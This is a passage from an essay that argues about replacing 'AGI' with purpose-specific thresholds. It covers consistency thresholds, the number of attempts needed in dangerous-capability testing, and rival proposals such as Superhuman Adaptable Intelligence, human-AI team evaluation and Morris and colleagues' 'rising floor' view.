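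A consistency threshold can also exclude a system that is useful for mathematics research. Suppose a system attempts 68 unsolved problems and proves two of them. Its 3% success rate would fail any consistency threshold an employer might set, but the two new theorems could be worth far more than a calculator's arithmetic. If the system writes its proofs in Lean, a program can check every step, so the 66 failures waste only time and computing power.

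A tester could fix this by testing the system together with the checker and counting a failure only when the pair outputs a false proof. The pair might then be almost perfectly consistent, but a system that never outputs a proof would be perfectly consistent too. The tester would therefore also need a capability threshold, such as at least one new proof per 100 problems.

A consistency threshold could do harm if it were applied to a dangerous ability. Suppose a model can break into a certain kind of computer network 3 times in 10. Its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is 0.007%, which falls far short of the standard we would use for a refund agent. But an attacker who can try ten times has a 97% chance of getting in at least once, so a government that waited for the ability to become consistent would act far too late.

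Even much rarer successes can matter. If a model works only 0.3% of the time, an attacker who can make 1,000 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Testers who gave the same model 20 attempts would have a 94% chance of seeing no successes. Testers therefore need to consider how many attempts an attacker could make before being caught, and run enough attempts to detect a success rate that low.

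Consistency still affects danger somewhat, because an attack may require several steps. If a model has a 30% chance of getting each of five steps right, and the attacker can't tell when a step has gone wrong, the whole attack works only about 0.2% of the time. If the attacker can check each step and try it up to ten times, the attack works about 87% of the time. The attacker's inability to check the model's work protects the public in the first case, but a better-informed attacker may be able to check it.

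### Different thresholds for different purposes

A defender of consistency thresholds can accept all three cases and give up on a single target. Each purpose would then have its own threshold, and only some of these would measure consistency.

| Purpose | What the target has to do | A suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| Research goal | Indicate whether researchers are making progress | How quickly systems learn new tasks, or their level in the weakest area |
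| Contract for a particular job | Settle whether the work was good enough | Rate of repeated success on the tasks in the contract |
| Long-term business partnership | Settle who owes what, and when | Dates and payment caps |
| Forecasting question | Give every reader the same answer | Fixed tests, with a stated number of attempts and passes |
| Safety trigger | Give warning early | At least one success in as many attempts as an attacker could make |
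| Handing over a job | Predict how often things will go wrong | Rate of repeated success, with separate limits for serious failures |

Using separate thresholds for different decisions is much better than replacing AGI with a single consistency threshold. The consistency threshold would apply only to decisions about particular jobs, where someone can list the tasks and the consequences of failure. A mathematician's assistant or a hacking tool wouldn't have to be as consistent as a bookkeeper. A company could also revise its safety triggers without renegotiating its contracts, because changing one threshold needn't affect the others.

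Todd similarly would prefer people to replace "AGI" with more precise milestones, such as AI that can automate coding, AI research or most remote work. AI Futures, a forecasting group, already does this. One of its milestones is the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace the entire software engineering staff of a company trying to build AGI. In a footnote, Todd suggests counting AI research as automated when progress would slow down more if a company stopped using the AI than if it fired all its human researchers. Companies are unlikely to test this directly, but the criterion clarifies what people are disagreeing about.

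Todd argues that there is a good reason to draw a line at the human level. An AI with a narrower range than people remains a tool that makes them more productive, whereas one that could do almost everything people do would be more like an addition to the workforce, or even a new species. It could also do the research that produces better AI. A government that gave up this single target and monitored separate thresholds for tax letters, contracts and refunds might not notice that one system had passed them all and could do a thousand other jobs as well.

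Todd also concedes that none of the alternatives is as catchy as "AGI". Catchiness matters for public debate, but not for contracts or safety rules, which lawyers and engineers will read closely anyway. People can keep using the term in conversation as long as nothing important depends on exactly when AI counts as AGI.

### Rival replacements

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, or SAI. An SAI could learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks humans can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. This is close to Chollet's view, but they reject his use of the word "general" and his preference for comparing progress with human intelligence.

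Goldfeder and colleagues argue mainly that humans aren't general either. Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the best chess player in history, but it isn't especially hard to write a program that beats him easily. In their view, he is good at chess only compared with other people, who are bad at it. Hassabis and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a human brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have enough of these, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems in practice.

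They are probably right about that fraction, but it hardly affects a human-level bar, because someone who wants a machine that can do what people do doesn't need people to be good at everything. The "no free lunch" theorem, which the paper uses to argue for specialised systems, hardly affects that bar either. It shows that no learning method is best for every possible problem, but it doesn't rule out one system being good at the much smaller set of problems people work on, many of which have a lot in common. The paper itself accepts that learning several tasks together can help when they share an underlying structure.

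SAI also falls short of the paper's own requirement that a goal be assessable. The definition depends on which tasks have "utility", a term Goldfeder and colleagues don't define. They also don't specify which new tasks to test, how well a system has to do to count as having learned one, or how much computing power it may use, so two testers could easily disagree about which of two systems learns faster. Yann LeCun, one of the four authors, helped develop one of the methods that the paper recommends as a route to SAI. That is a reason for other people to choose the tasks, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

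A test could usefully combine speed of learning with consistency. A tester could give a system an unfamiliar job and count how many examples it needs before it handles the next 59 cases without a mistake. If the tester fixes in advance when to start counting, 59 correct cases in a row are enough to show a success rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence. A system that needs 20 examples is more adaptable than one that needs 2,000, though both have shown that they can do the job. This would meet part of Chollet's objection while keeping a definite pass mark, although someone would still have to choose the jobs.

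Another possible target is how well people and AI perform together. Kulveit and colleagues favour this target. They would still test AI on its own for quick screening and for cases like self-driving cars, but would test systems with real human participants before they go into service. They cite research by Bansal and others, which found that making an AI more accurate can make the team perform worse because people find the AI's mistakes harder to predict.

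This can happen even when the reviewer does nothing wrong. Suppose 10% of a company's invoices are foreign, and an agent gets all of those wrong and no others. A reviewer checks every foreign invoice, so no mistakes get through. An update then halves the agent's error rate to 5% but spreads the errors evenly over all the invoices. If the reviewer still checks only the foreign ones, 4.5% of all invoices now go out wrong. The company is worse off even though the new version has a higher success rate. A consistency threshold for work that people will review should therefore include a limit on how many mistakes get past the reviewer.

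Kulveit and colleagues also point out that tests of whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon already measure what a human and an AI can do together. Testing the AI alone would underestimate the danger, since a person can supply what the model lacks.

Some critics oppose replacing AGI with any single target. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, a 2025 position paper by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, argues that the term creates an illusion of consensus and encourages people to treat a choice of values as a technical matter. They want researchers to pursue several specific goals and to involve a wider range of people in choosing them. A consistency threshold for a particular job would fit this approach, but one universal threshold would repeat the mistake they see in AGI.

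Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that no level of capability will suddenly transform the economy, because the economic effect depends on how quickly businesses and institutions adopt the technology. If they are right, it is not very important to know when AI reaches AGI or a consistency threshold. An airline whose agent passes a 99% threshold will still need months to change its procedures. But their argument is weaker for dangerous abilities, since a criminal with a working attack doesn't have to wait for anyone's procedures to change.

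### AGI as a rising floor

Morris and colleagues defend AGI by treating it as a rising floor rather than a single endpoint. They argue that a system with a very low floor is unlikely to change society much, even if some of its abilities are far above that floor. Brilliance at mathematics, for example, is of limited use in a system that can't plan or remember.

They also expect dangerous spikes to become more likely as the floor rises. If so, a government that watched only for specific abilities would miss the general improvement that makes the next spike possible. This is a good reason to keep measuring breadth, which a set of narrow consistency thresholds would not capture.

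But Morris and colleagues concede that spikes in certain areas could transform society long before the floor reaches AGI, and that people who track only the floor could be surprised by a sudden jump in one ability. The floor is therefore unsafe as the only trigger for precautions, just as AGI is. Their claim that a higher floor makes dangerous spikes more likely is still a hypothesis. To test it, researchers would need results for many models on the same broad set of abilities, and records of when each dangerous ability first appeared.

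A consistency threshold could make the floor more meaningful. At present, a system might get credit for an ability because it succeeded once or had a high enough average. A tester could instead count the floor as raised only when the system succeeds repeatedly in every required area, at a rate based on how consistently people succeed. Requiring 99% in 100 areas would be far too expensive, but 80% in ten broad areas might be affordable. The threshold would then be part of the definition of AGI, not a replacement for it.
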